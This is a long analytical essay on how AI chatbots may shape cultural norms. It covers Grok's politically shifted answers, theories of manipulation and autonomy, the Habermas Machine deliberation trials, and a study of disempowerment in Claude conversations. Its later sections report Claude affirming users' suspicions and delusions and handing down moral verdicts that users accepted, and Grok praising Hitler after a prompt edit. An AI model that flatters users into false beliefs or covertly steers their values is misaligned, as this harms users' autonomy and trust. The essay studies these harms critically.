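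In early July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI deleted that instruction and mainly blamed other instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about causing offence. Those had been active for about 16 hours.

A quieter change that week is more relevant to culture. When asked to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, Grok answered polarization driven by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates instead. The New York Times reported the exchange and also asked Grok political questions under successive versions of the prompt. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third had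 moved left, mostly on social issues.

xAI changed what Grok told everyone about a question of values overnight, whereas Rede Globo's writers needed years of novelas to present small families as normal. But xAI had only crude control over the direction of the change, as the movement to the left shows, and it could undo an edit as quickly as it had made one. The public noticed the praise of Hitler immediately, but it took systematic testing to reveal the shift on economic questions. The episode is evidence about Grok's answers, not its users' beliefs, and speed alone doesn't determine whether such an edit amounts to engineering a norm.

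### Chosen, imposed and inherited values

A chatbot may decline to give its opinion of abortion because its developer chose that behavior, because a government required it, or because the model learned it from cautious professional writing. Different people would have to act to change the behavior in each case.

The best-documented values are those that developers choose, though the documents describe only what developers intend. The legal scholar Yuval Shany thinks Claude's constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency but could have gone further (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Outsiders have a much harder time examining the training examples and rater instructions that turn these intentions into behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which outside groups, including the evaluation organization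 METR, write questions that Claude answers about a sample of real conversations. This gives outsiders some means of checking, but Anthropic chose the groups, and Claude reads the conversations for them.

Governments publish their requirements, but companies rarely disclose which answers they changed to comply. Chinese models fall in the self-expression half of the cultural map, but this provides almost no evidence about the effect of China's rules, because none of the map's questions concerns the Communist Party or Taiwan.

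The origins of inherited values are the least well documented. Tao and colleagues attributed the Western lean to the training text. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that this fully explains it, because the Chinese models share the lean and AceGPT, which had additional training on Arabic text, showed no sign of moving towards Arab countries. This is weak evidence against the training-text explanation, since they questioned every model in English and AceGPT could not be placed reliably on the map. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own data, does not yet know which properties of that data make Claude warmer in Hindi than in Russian. Researchers could separate inherited values from chosen ones by asking a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, but companies seldom release the untuned versions of their leading models.

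## The difference between norms formed deliberately and norms engineered

Nearly every norm has people who promoted it. Parents teach children to tell the truth long before the children can argue about it. Legislators in many countries made drivers wear seat belts, and people who have never read the law now feel uneasy without one. The diamond company De Beers spent decades advertising engagement rings. If a norm were engineered whenever someone promoted it, hardly any norm would count as deliberately formed. So although a norm can look engineered when it results from one company's choices about what a chatbot tells hundreds of millions of people, the company's role alone doesn't make it so.

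Schools and legislatures also shape norms on purpose, so the distinction has to rest on whether the people bound by a norm agree to it. The distinction is harder to draw than it looks, because a skilled campaigner can produce that agreement.

### Producing consent

In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), Edward Bernays, an American publicist who helped to create the public relations profession, defended engineering public support. By engineering he meant using research and tested methods to win support for an idea or programme. A campaigner should first find out what the public believes, whom it listens to, and which conscious and subconscious motives move it. He should then choose themes that appeal to those motives, work through the leaders of unions, churches and women's clubs, and create events that newspapers will report. Bernays's best-known event took place at Easter 1929, when young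 women smoked on New York's Fifth Avenue as a gesture of equality with men, and he did not publicise that he was working for the American Tobacco Company.

Bernays called the engineering of consent "the very essence of the democratic process". He argued that freedom of speech includes the freedom to persuade, and that every leader ultimately depends on public approval. By his figures, the average American adult had only six years of schooling, and he thought a leader in a crisis often couldn't wait for everyone to understand the issue. But he said campaigns should supplement education without replacing it, and that leaders can take their followers only in a direction the followers want to go. He also expected leaders to compete with one another, and he admitted that demagogues could use the same techniques just as successfully.

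Much of this is ordinary politics. A senator who tests her slogans before she campaigns for a law hasn't cheated anyone. But this defence works only if people can recognize a campaign and can hear from the other side. In *Propaganda*, as quoted in SourceWatch's *Edward Bernays*, Bernays claimed that it was possible, within limits, to "regiment the masses according to our will without their knowing about it". People who don't know about a campaign can't argue with it, so their agreement is evidence of the campaigner's skill, and we learn little about the norm from it.

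### Agreement that counts

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set a stricter standard than Bernays, who asked whether people would support a programme. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion, where anyone may object and only the better argument counts. A seat-belt law probably meets this standard, since even drivers who dislike belts can see the case for them. A rule that women may not own property fails, since women have no reason to accept it. No real society holds discussions like this, so the standard is more useful for comparing procedures than for deciding whether a particular norm is valid.

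Even when people agree to a norm freely, their agreement may not show what they would choose if they had other options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined preferences that adapt to circumstances, like those of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman from a village where no girl goes to school may sincerely say that she never wanted to go. Elster distinguished such cases from manipulation because nobody need have persuaded her. AI could have a similar effect. If companion programs had driven a town's clubs and cafés out of business, residents might sincerely prefer the programs, but we would learn little from this about what they would choose if they still had both.

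### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines the wrong that Bernays's critics have in mind. It describes persuasion as an open appeal to a person's ability to weigh her options, and coercion as the removal of every acceptable option but one. Manipulation is hidden influence, which steers a person's decision without her knowing. She would therefore explain her own action wrongly, unlike someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint and knows why he did it.

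The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought it too difficult to spell out how much people must know before an influence stops being hidden. Susser and colleagues argue that a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets needn't explain the psychology that makes them effective, because smokers can guess roughly who put the warnings there and how they work. But if smokers discovered that the alcohol industry had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that people would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated. An influence is open enough, then, if people's ordinary assumptions about its source and purpose are correct. Someone who asks Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilization presumably assumes that its answer reflects what the model has learned, and doesn't expect it to depend on whether Grok's owner disliked an earlier answer.

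Manipulation doesn't require lies. Minnesota told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, to encourage the other 10% to pay. The figure was true, but Susser and colleagues think the message was plausibly manipulative, depending on whether the state conveyed it in a way that hid its purpose. They do think manipulation requires intent. People know that causes outside their awareness affect them all the time, but they don't expect somebody to secretly meddle with their decisions.

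Other philosophers hold that manipulation can be open, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who sees the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so if she gives in, she has either been coerced or acted on a bad reason. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warning people didn't protect them, which counts against this reply. A test for engineered norms therefore has to cover both how an influence works and whether people know about it.

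### Legitimate changes of value

Changes in values are also hard to judge because there is no neutral standpoint from which to do it. A change may look like a loss by a person's old values and a gain by her new ones. The researcher Nora Ammann includes this difficulty in what she calls the "value change problem". She proposes judging the process that produced the change rather than whether the new values are good.

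She illustrates it with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that the music has something to offer that he can't yet hear, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches jazz videos because a recommender algorithm keeps supplying them. Daniel could have slowed down, stopped or changed direction at any point, and Elsa largely could not. Finley's case is ambiguous because nobody applied any force, but Finley never set out to change, and the company built the recommender mainly to make money. Many people who change their views while using a chatbot will be in a similar position.

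When a norm binds a whole society, one person's ability to stop using chatbots isn't enough, because that person still lives among neighbours whose expectations the chatbots may have altered. The group has to be able to change course, which requires some way to notice the change and object to it together.

### Five criteria

These accounts suggest five criteria for a deliberately formed norm. Each is a matter of degree.

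1. *Disclosure.* People can tell roughly who is trying to influence them and why. This comes from Susser and colleagues.
2. *Reasons.* The influence gives people considerations that they can examine and reject, as Habermas requires.
3. *Contestability.* The people affected can object, and their objections can change the result. This is also Habermas's requirement.
4. *Reversibility.* People keep real alternatives and can go back to them. Elster's fox and Ammann's Elsa both lack this.
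5. *Dispersed control.* No single party decides what everyone hears. Bernays's own defence relies on competition between leaders.

The table applies the criteria to one typical example from each of five sources of norms. The citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence and recommend a policy.

| Source of the norm | Disclosed? | Works through reasons? | Contestable? | Reversible? | Free of a single controller? |
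|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Yes | Yes | Yes for members, less so for everyone else | Yes, a legislature can reject or repeal the policy | Mostly, though organizers choose the question and the experts |
| Public-health campaign | Yes | Partly, since it may also use fear or disgust | Yes, through the press and elections | Usually | Partly, since critics can answer the government |
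| Soap opera written to change attitudes | Often not to viewers | Partly, through characters whom viewers imitate | Weakly | Slowly, once viewers have taught their children | Depends on rival channels |
| Chatbot with default values | Partly, since developers publish their aims but can't list every default | Sometimes | Hardly, since arguing with an answer doesn't change it for other users | Easily at first, less so once people teach the values to one another | No, within each product |
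| Covert persuasion campaign | No | Sometimes | Only after exposure | Depends on how far it has spread | No, although rivals may run their own |

The criteria can conflict. A company can correct a chatbot's defaults overnight because it alone controls them, while no one controls a custom that millions of families maintain, and changing it may take generations. Dispersed control therefore protects people against a bad author but makes mistakes harder to undo.

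Making norms contestable takes time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2026 paper by some of the researchers behind an AI mediator, gives the example of the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Patients, advocates and experts helped to replace a simpler rule with one that weighs ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised the result. But the process took many years, as the paper concedes, and kidneys were still allocated under the old rule in the meantime. In cases like this, Bernays's leader has some reason to be impatient.

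Reversibility isn't always desirable either. Someone who learns to read can't go back to seeing letters as meaningless shapes, and nobody considers that a flaw in education. Societies also deliberately make some norms hard to reverse, such as the ban on slavery. One reader of Ammann's argument compared some changes to crossing a rope bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might reasonably choose such a crossing in advance. It matters that people can examine the commitment before they make it and still criticize it afterwards.

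An influence can also appear to work through reasons when people have no real chance to check them. In the persuasion trials, the AI gave people far more reasons than anyone could have checked in the time available.

It is therefore better to classify a norm by weighting the entries in its row of the table than by counting the favourable ones. Contestability deserves the most weight, because people who can object effectively can demand disclosure, expose bad reasons and call for a reversal. Disclosure comes next, since people rarely contest what they haven't noticed. On this weighting, the public-health campaign is closer to the citizens' assembly than to the soap opera, even though a single ministry may run it.

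### Norms that nobody chose

Many norms are neither formed deliberately nor engineered. The preference for small families that Brazil's novelas encouraged is an example of a third category, cultural drift.

Technology has long been a source of changes in values. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) builds on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's account, now more than fifty years old, of how societies acquire values, abandon them, or redistribute them among their members. Any of these changes can be a by-product of a decision about something else.

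Much of AI's influence on norms may be a side effect of decisions made for other reasons. Suppose a company worried about lawsuits trains its chatbot to recommend a professional counsellor whenever a user mentions grief. Ten years later, people regard counselling as the normal response to a death, and relatives hesitate to visit uninvited. Neither the company, which wanted to avoid liability, nor its users, who wanted comfort, intended this norm. Defaults that a model inherits from its training text are even less deliberate.

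By Susser and colleagues' definition this isn't manipulation, because nobody intended a hidden influence. But once someone measures the effect, leaving it in place becomes a decision. Anthropic now knows that Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian. As far as anyone can tell, it didn't plan the difference, but people can now ask it to justify keeping it. A company that kept a default because it liked the social effect would have moved from drift to engineering, even if it never changed the model's instructions. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, and the company would have good reason to call it drift.

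Unintended drift can be harmful, but it has one clear advantage over engineering, which is that nobody is adjusting the influence to get past people's resistance. There may also be nobody who wants to keep the influence, so a company that learns of it can drop it without giving up anything it wanted.

Drift is harder to correct than deliberate engineering. Someone who engineers a norm has a goal, checks whether the campaign is working and can be held to account if it does harm. With drift, there may be nobody to notice the harm, and the people affected have no opponent to argue with. Hanson makes much the same complaint about modern norms in general. Susser and colleagues suggest that accidental influences don't undermine people's sense that their decisions are their own. That seems right for weather or accidents of geography, but it is less convincing when a few identifiable companies could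 find out what their defaults do and choose not to look. Covert engineering by someone with bad aims is still the worst case, but a well-meant campaign that is openly disclosed is probably safer than drift that nobody monitors.

### The Habermas Machine

If AI can produce norms by accident, it might also help people form them deliberately. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports the first large trial. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

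Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members never spoke to one another, and each first wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the leading statements to the group. Members ranked these themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner and then ranked revised statements. Each question took about 15 minutes.

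In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each group also wrote statements, with some training and the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%, a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The AI's statements were longer, at about 126 words to 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative. The paper's summary also lists "perceived fairness" as an advantage, but the judges saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions. They did think the AI's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

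After the criticism stage, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They may have preferred it because they had put more effort into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment in which some revised statements ignored the criticisms. Groups ranked those statements below the ones that used the criticisms. This is good evidence that people's objections changed the result, as the contestability criterion requires.

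Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one net switch to the larger side for every five group discussions. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, the score didn't change. But opinions also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests that the procedure matters more than whether an AI writes the statement.

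In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after the criticisms. Even so, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. A minority could therefore gain influence over the wording of a statement and still lose some of its members to the majority.

The team also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Participants considered nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence of a shift on three other questions and none on Brexit.

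When many groups move in the same direction, the AI may be pushing them. Tessler and colleagues conclude that it wasn't, because groups whose statements leaned further to one side were not significantly more likely to move that way (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence, because the estimate was in the direction of an effect and too imprecise to rule one out, and a comparison between groups could miss a slant that all of them shared. Participants were also surveyed straight after the sessions, so we don't know whether any of the new views lasted.

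### What the critics say, and what came next

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several objections to the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a system that searches for the statement with the most support may work against the freedom of discussion he cared about. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of goal, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also argue that such tools take the politics out of public decisions and weaken the organizations that stand between citizens and the state.

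Tessler and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, pointing out that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where everyone stands. That answers the worry about forced consensus if the statements do record disagreement, but rewarding endorsement encourages statements that play it down. This danger grows with the size of the group. The 2026 follow-up warns that a statement acceptable to thousands of people could be short and bland. It proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages, so that residents can inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real public decision.

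The second model's predictions are another weak point. If it misjudges what people who write in non-standard English would prefer, those people in effect have less of a vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests showing participants the predictions so they can correct any errors. It also acknowledges that private exchanges with a machine may not build the trust that people gain by meeting. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* makes this its main concern, arguing that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

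Ireland's Citizens' Assembly also heard from experts with a range of views. The British trial included no evidence or testimony, and the mediator couldn't check facts, so a group that started with a false belief about immigration could warmly endorse a statement based on it.

AI speeds up the mediator's work but leaves participants with as much reading and writing as before, so *Habermolt* (2026) makes the more radical proposal that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. In principle, this would let far more people take part. But a norm that representatives negotiated in people's absence would meet the criterion of contestability only if those people later read the result and could reject it.

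The Habermas Machine does fairly well on the five criteria. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, they gave reasons, and their criticisms had an effect. Nothing they agreed to was binding, so they could easily reverse it. Control is the exception, because one company's researchers chose the questions and trained both models. A public body could take over choosing the questions more easily than training the models. The trial shows that AI can help small groups word a position they can share. Forming a norm takes longer, since people also have to live by the position, see its effects and argue about it again.

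### When the engineered norm is better

All this assumes that deliberation is worth the delay, which is not obvious. Suppose a secret campaign could halve domestic violence within five years, while an honest public debate would take thirty. A woman whose husband would have beaten her during those extra twenty-five years has little reason to care how the better norm came about.

Susser and colleagues discuss a gentler version. Your friends know you plan to spend the evening drinking, even though you agree you shouldn't. They know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, without telling you why. You stay sober, which is a better decision by your own standards, but your friends have still manipulated you. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can sometimes be justified, for example to save a kidnapping victim, but they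 count it as a harm that the benefits have to outweigh.

Ammann's proposal has a bigger drawback. She concedes that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow gave everyone a say. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse.

One reply is that constructing values is part of what makes them ours. On the view that there are no moral facts independent of human judgement, the only standard for a better norm is what a society's members would work out together, so an engineer who skips that process has no other standard that could make the norm right. The reply has some force even if there are moral facts. People who reached a norm through argument know its purpose, so they can apply it to unforeseen cases and drop it when it no longer serves that purpose. People who absorbed the same norm from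 a hidden campaign may follow it just as faithfully without knowing when to make an exception.

This argument is convincing for questions such as what grown children owe their parents, where a slow debate mostly harms the people having it. It is much weaker where the delay harms others. Victims of violence need protection whether or not their attackers feel that the norm is their own. Governments can usually use legal coercion before anyone resorts to secret persuasion, and everyone can see a law and legislators can repeal it.

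A norm's origin does not settle the matter either. Most people get their first values from their parents without being asked, and later make some of those values their own by questioning them. People could question an engineered norm in the same way if the engineers disclosed what they had done. Approval alone would prove little, since Elsa approves of jazz too. But if people kept the norm after learning where it came from, hearing the case against it and seeing others live without it, their agreement would no longer depend on the campaign. A campaigner who can't risk that disclosure has reason to doubt that the norm is as good as he thinks.

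## What AI-driven cultural change would do to agency and epistemic autonomy

Whether people lose anything by adopting an engineered norm depends partly on what makes a belief or value their own. Some philosophers say it is whether they would still accept the belief or value after reflecting on how they acquired it, while others say it is whether they had good reasons to trust whoever supplied it. Neither view requires people to work out all their beliefs and values alone.

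### Why autonomy can't mean independence

The argument for using a particular shield in a nuclear reactor combines particle physics, chemistry and nuclear engineering, and no one person can check every step. In *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes this example from Elijah Millgram and calls complete intellectual independence a "pipe dream" wherever expert knowledge is rich.

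Even on questions that a person could investigate, somebody else is usually at least as likely to get the answer right. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Finnur Dellsén asks why anyone who could get an equally reliable opinion without effort should bother to think for herself. A good chatbot puts people close to that position on many factual questions. Some philosophers accept that there is no reason to bother. Michael Huemer considers critical thinking irresponsible because it is less reliable than other methods, such as asking experts.

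A common reply is that nobody can understand something on another person's behalf. Dellsén agrees that understanding takes mental work but denies that it takes independent judgement. A student can learn from a teacher how the spread of an epidemic depends on the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, and understand it well, without asking whether the teacher is right. Dellsén instead argues that people who judge for themselves make their community more reliable, even if they gain nothing personally.

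### Values that survive reflection

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an addict who takes a drug but wishes he did not act on his craving for it. Such a man can say that the force moving him is not his own, according to lecture notes from Pomona College. In Frankfurt's view, people exercise free will when they act on the desires they want to act on. But an outside influence could shape both what people desire and which desires they want to act on. For example, an app that made someone crave expensive handbags could also make her proud of the craving.

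Gerald Dworkin therefore required the reflection itself to be free of manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and unacceptable social conditioning, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*. The theory then needs an account of which social conditioning is unacceptable.

John Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that a person is autonomous with respect to a value if she would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed. Alienation is stronger than regret and involves wanting to reject the value and resist its effects. In his example, a revolutionary discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disown her devotion after learning this, her autonomy is in doubt.

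The test is her attitude to the value in light of its history, not her attitude to the history itself. Someone may think her parents were too strict and still accept the person she became. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an earlier version of the theory, in which the test was whether she resisted the development of the desire, or would have. The two versions can lead to different conclusions about a chatbot's influence, because a user might have objected to a nudge and yet be happy with the result.

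Christman's test concerns only what would happen if a person reflected on one trait at a time. It doesn't require people to examine their values constantly, which could do harm. A woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her marriage, for example, may damage it even if she has decided to stay. But the reflection doesn't count if its outcome was fixed in advance, for example by drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little room for questions.

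### Knowing whom to trust

Nguyen asks how well people choose the experts they rely on. Someone who accepts every claim to authority at face value is intellectually servile, but someone who finds her own reasons for trusting an expert has what he calls meta-autonomy, even if she can't follow the expert's arguments.

Those reasons can come from litmus tests, Nguyen's term for results that an outsider can recognize. Anyone can test a supposed expert at throwing axes by watching whether he hits the target. Few passengers understand aeronautical engineering, but they know that planes rarely crash. Trust can also pass between connected fields. Nuclear engineering depends on theoretical physics, so a working reactor is some evidence for the physics. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a field a cognitive island if it has no litmus test and no link to a field that has one.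 People need expertise in such a field to recognize its experts.

A chatbot answers questions about tax, heart disease and forgiveness in the same fluent style. A user who has found it reliable on tax may therefore trust it on forgiveness, although being right about tax is no evidence that it gives good advice about forgiveness. Chatbots can also hide the choice between sources. *Position* (2026) contrasts search results, which show rival sources side by side, with a chatbot's single answer, and argues that users who treat the chatbot as an oracle stop deciding for themselves which authorities to believe.

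*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that language models cannot deserve trust, because they have no internal way to verify what they write. But people can reasonably rely on an aircraft, which has no judgement either. Marchal and colleagues likewise allow that an AI system can give justified answers without understanding them, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. This defence works only where someone can measure reliability, so it helps little on a cognitive island.

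### A chatbot's view on eating meat

Suppose Rosa, who grew up eating meat, asks a chatbot whether she should stop. It tells her that pigs suffer on intensive farms, that most adults can stay healthy without meat, and that the pleasure of eating bacon doesn't justify that suffering. She doesn't check these claims because the chatbot has always been right about her tax return, and she gives up meat that week. A year later she thinks of herself as a vegetarian and is glad of it.

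On Christman's account, her autonomy depends on how she would react to learning the history of her conviction. She might learn that the chatbot tends to argue against eating meat because the people who rated its answers preferred compassionate ones. The conviction is her own if she would still hold it because pigs suffer regardless, but not if she would feel that somebody had planted it and want to be rid of it. Her earlier habit of eating meat deserves the same scrutiny, since it came from what her parents served.

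Nguyen's account is less favourable to Rosa, even if she would never disown her conviction. Her experience with tax gave her no reason to trust the chatbot about pigs. She had some reason for caution about health because, according to an argument Nguyen cites, nutrition science has reversed itself too often for laypeople to trust it. She had the least basis for trusting the claim about bacon, yet she relied on trust there. That claim is a moral one, and philosophers who doubt that anyone can identify moral experts point out that morality has no clear litmus test.

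She could have used the chatbot for facts, checked them elsewhere and judged the moral premise herself. This would also have prepared her for new circumstances, an advantage of intellectual autonomy that Nguyen credits Philip Nickel with identifying. If shops start selling meat grown from cells, someone has to know that the objection was to suffering, not just that meat is wrong, to work out whether it still applies.

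The opposite verdicts apply to her brother Paul. He compares several independent sources, confirms what the chatbot told him about farms, thinks the moral argument through and stops eating meat. But the conviction feels foreign to him. It spoils Sunday lunch at his grandmother's, and he would get rid of it if he could. He is alienated from his new belief even though he chose carefully whom to trust.

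Paul's resentment may not settle the matter either, because reflection can mislead. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's character Jude, who tells himself that his love for his cousin is only friendly concern. Paul may likewise call the conviction foreign because his family would, even though it now guides most of what he does.

Knowing when to trust is close to epistemic autonomy, while endorsing a value on reflection is closer to agency. Cultural change could affect the two differently. If a million people did what Rosa did, a survey might find them all content with their new value, even though few of them had any basis for telling good moral advice from bad.

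### Would people notice a loss?

In *Memetic Capture*, Subramanyam Sahoo argues that cultural disempowerment makes itself hard to notice. People can tell when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but they judge cultural change by values they acquired from their culture. If AI alters those values, people will judge the change by the altered ones and may feel no loss. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, public consultations and elections are insufficient safeguards, because they work only if people recognize the problem, and therefore wants protections in place before capture occurs.

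The argument does show that satisfaction is poor evidence of autonomy, since Rosa would report the same contentment whether she had thought her way to vegetarianism or absorbed it. It doesn't establish that memetic capture is happening. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents progressively displace the ways communities produce, select, pass on and contest their culture. The culture then no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and people can no longer recognize the displacement. Concealment is therefore part of his definition, not an empirical finding. The Sydney episode, which he calls a small case of capture, doesn't fit that definition because users and journalists noticed Sydney almost immediately.

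Sahoo's reference to preferences causes another difficulty, because a culture that AI had reshaped might respond perfectly to the preferences that AI had given people. To explain what was wrong with such a culture, Sahoo would need an account of flourishing that doesn't depend on what people want.

His reasoning also applies to schools and religions. Children who learn to read usually come to value reading, and children raised in a faith judge their upbringing partly by its teachings. If that were enough for capture, everyone would always have been captured, and AI would pose no new problem. Christman's theory can separate the cases. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons* explains that the theory counts people as autonomous even if they have never questioned their deep commitments, provided that sustained reflection would not alienate them from those commitments. By this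 standard, a religious school is acceptable unless it severely limits its pupils' chances to raise questions. Researchers could apply part of the same test to a chatbot by asking it for the best case against its usual view.

Without such a test, the claim of capture becomes unfalsifiable, because complaints would count as evidence of harm, and a lack of complaints would count as evidence that the harm was hidden. The harm would be completely hidden only if all of people's relevant values changed together. More often, people can use one value to criticize another. For example, someone may leave a childhood religion because its leaders didn't live up to its teaching on honesty.

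Dissent is one outside check, especially when it comes from people the change has hardly reached, such as those who avoid chatbots. Every cultural change has critics, so their existence proves little. It would be stronger evidence if people who had lived both with and without an AI companion mostly preferred life without one. But critics are less independent if they develop their arguments with the same few chatbots as everyone else.

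Researchers can compare groups as long as some use AI much less than others or use systems with different leanings. These comparisons can show that AI changed people's values, but not whether the change was bad. They will no longer be possible once everyone uses similar systems.

It would also help to see whether people's values change back after they stop using AI. If they return to their old views within months and feel relieved, the new views probably depended on continued exposure. If they keep the new views, they may have made them their own, or the influence may have lasted without their understanding it. For example, people who kept opinions they had picked up from a biased writing assistant, even after learning about the bias, might pass Christman's test, unless the assistant had also distorted their reflection.

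Anyone who claims that AI has captured a culture should say in advance what evidence would count against the claim. It would lose much of its support if people who gave up AI neither changed their values nor regretted having used it, and if dissenters could still persuade others.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of lost agency in 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead the user to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with their values. They also looked for signs that these effects had actually occurred.

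| What AI could distort | How the potential arises | A severe example | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude supplies or confirms a false picture | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user hands over moral judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions or messages that express values | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

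Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such conversations a day. The risk is concentrated in subjects where norms matter most. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, the largest category.

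The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude itself did the rating. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so being one level off could mean calling a severe case moderate.

When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it more often did so by agreeing emphatically with a suspicion the user already had, and the user then built on the agreement. Claude seldom invented a story. Users also asked it moral questions, such as whether they had behaved badly or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave a verdict, and they rarely challenged it.

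Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted them and said things like "it wasn't me", which is very close to what Christman means by alienation. Most of the people who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had affirmed expressed no regret and kept believing them. They apparently endorsed their beliefs, but they had trusted Claude on a subject where it was wrong.

Sharma and colleagues detected no distortion of value judgements. Of their results, this one bears most directly on culture, but it's nearly uninformative because they could detect such a distortion only if the user recognized it and mentioned it in the same conversation. If Sahoo is right, this method would miss the most thorough changes in values. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that finding no cases is not evidence that there were none.

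A separate sample covered more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where there were signs that Claude had actually distorted a user's values or actions, but this is unsurprising because those signs often included the user's regret.

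People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable answer. Even so, the ratings give companies a reason not to treat approval as proof that a chatbot serves people well. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers for use in training. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Its choices did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so training with such a model might not make the problem worse but would be unlikely to fix it.

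Moderate and severe disempowerment potential grew more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The trend is therefore weak evidence that newer models are more disempowering.

### Reliance and lasting gains

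Some users told Claude that they could not manage without it, and asked for guidance on matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. Sharma and colleagues analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance. In about a quarter, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. In most of the rest, the user had some support, but Claude filled gaps in it.

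This is good evidence that some people depend heavily on AI, but not that AI made them dependent. Someone whose friends have drifted away may turn to AI because it is available at night. Researchers also can't tell from single conversations whether a person has lost a skill. They would need to test people's unaided skills before and after months of AI use, and compare the results with those of similar people who had not used it.

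The effect on agency and epistemic autonomy depends largely on which skills people lose. Someone who has a chatbot write every message to her partner might lose a skill she needs to act on her values, because people often discover what they feel by working out what to say. On Nguyen's account, the skill most worth protecting is the ability to tell good advice from bad.

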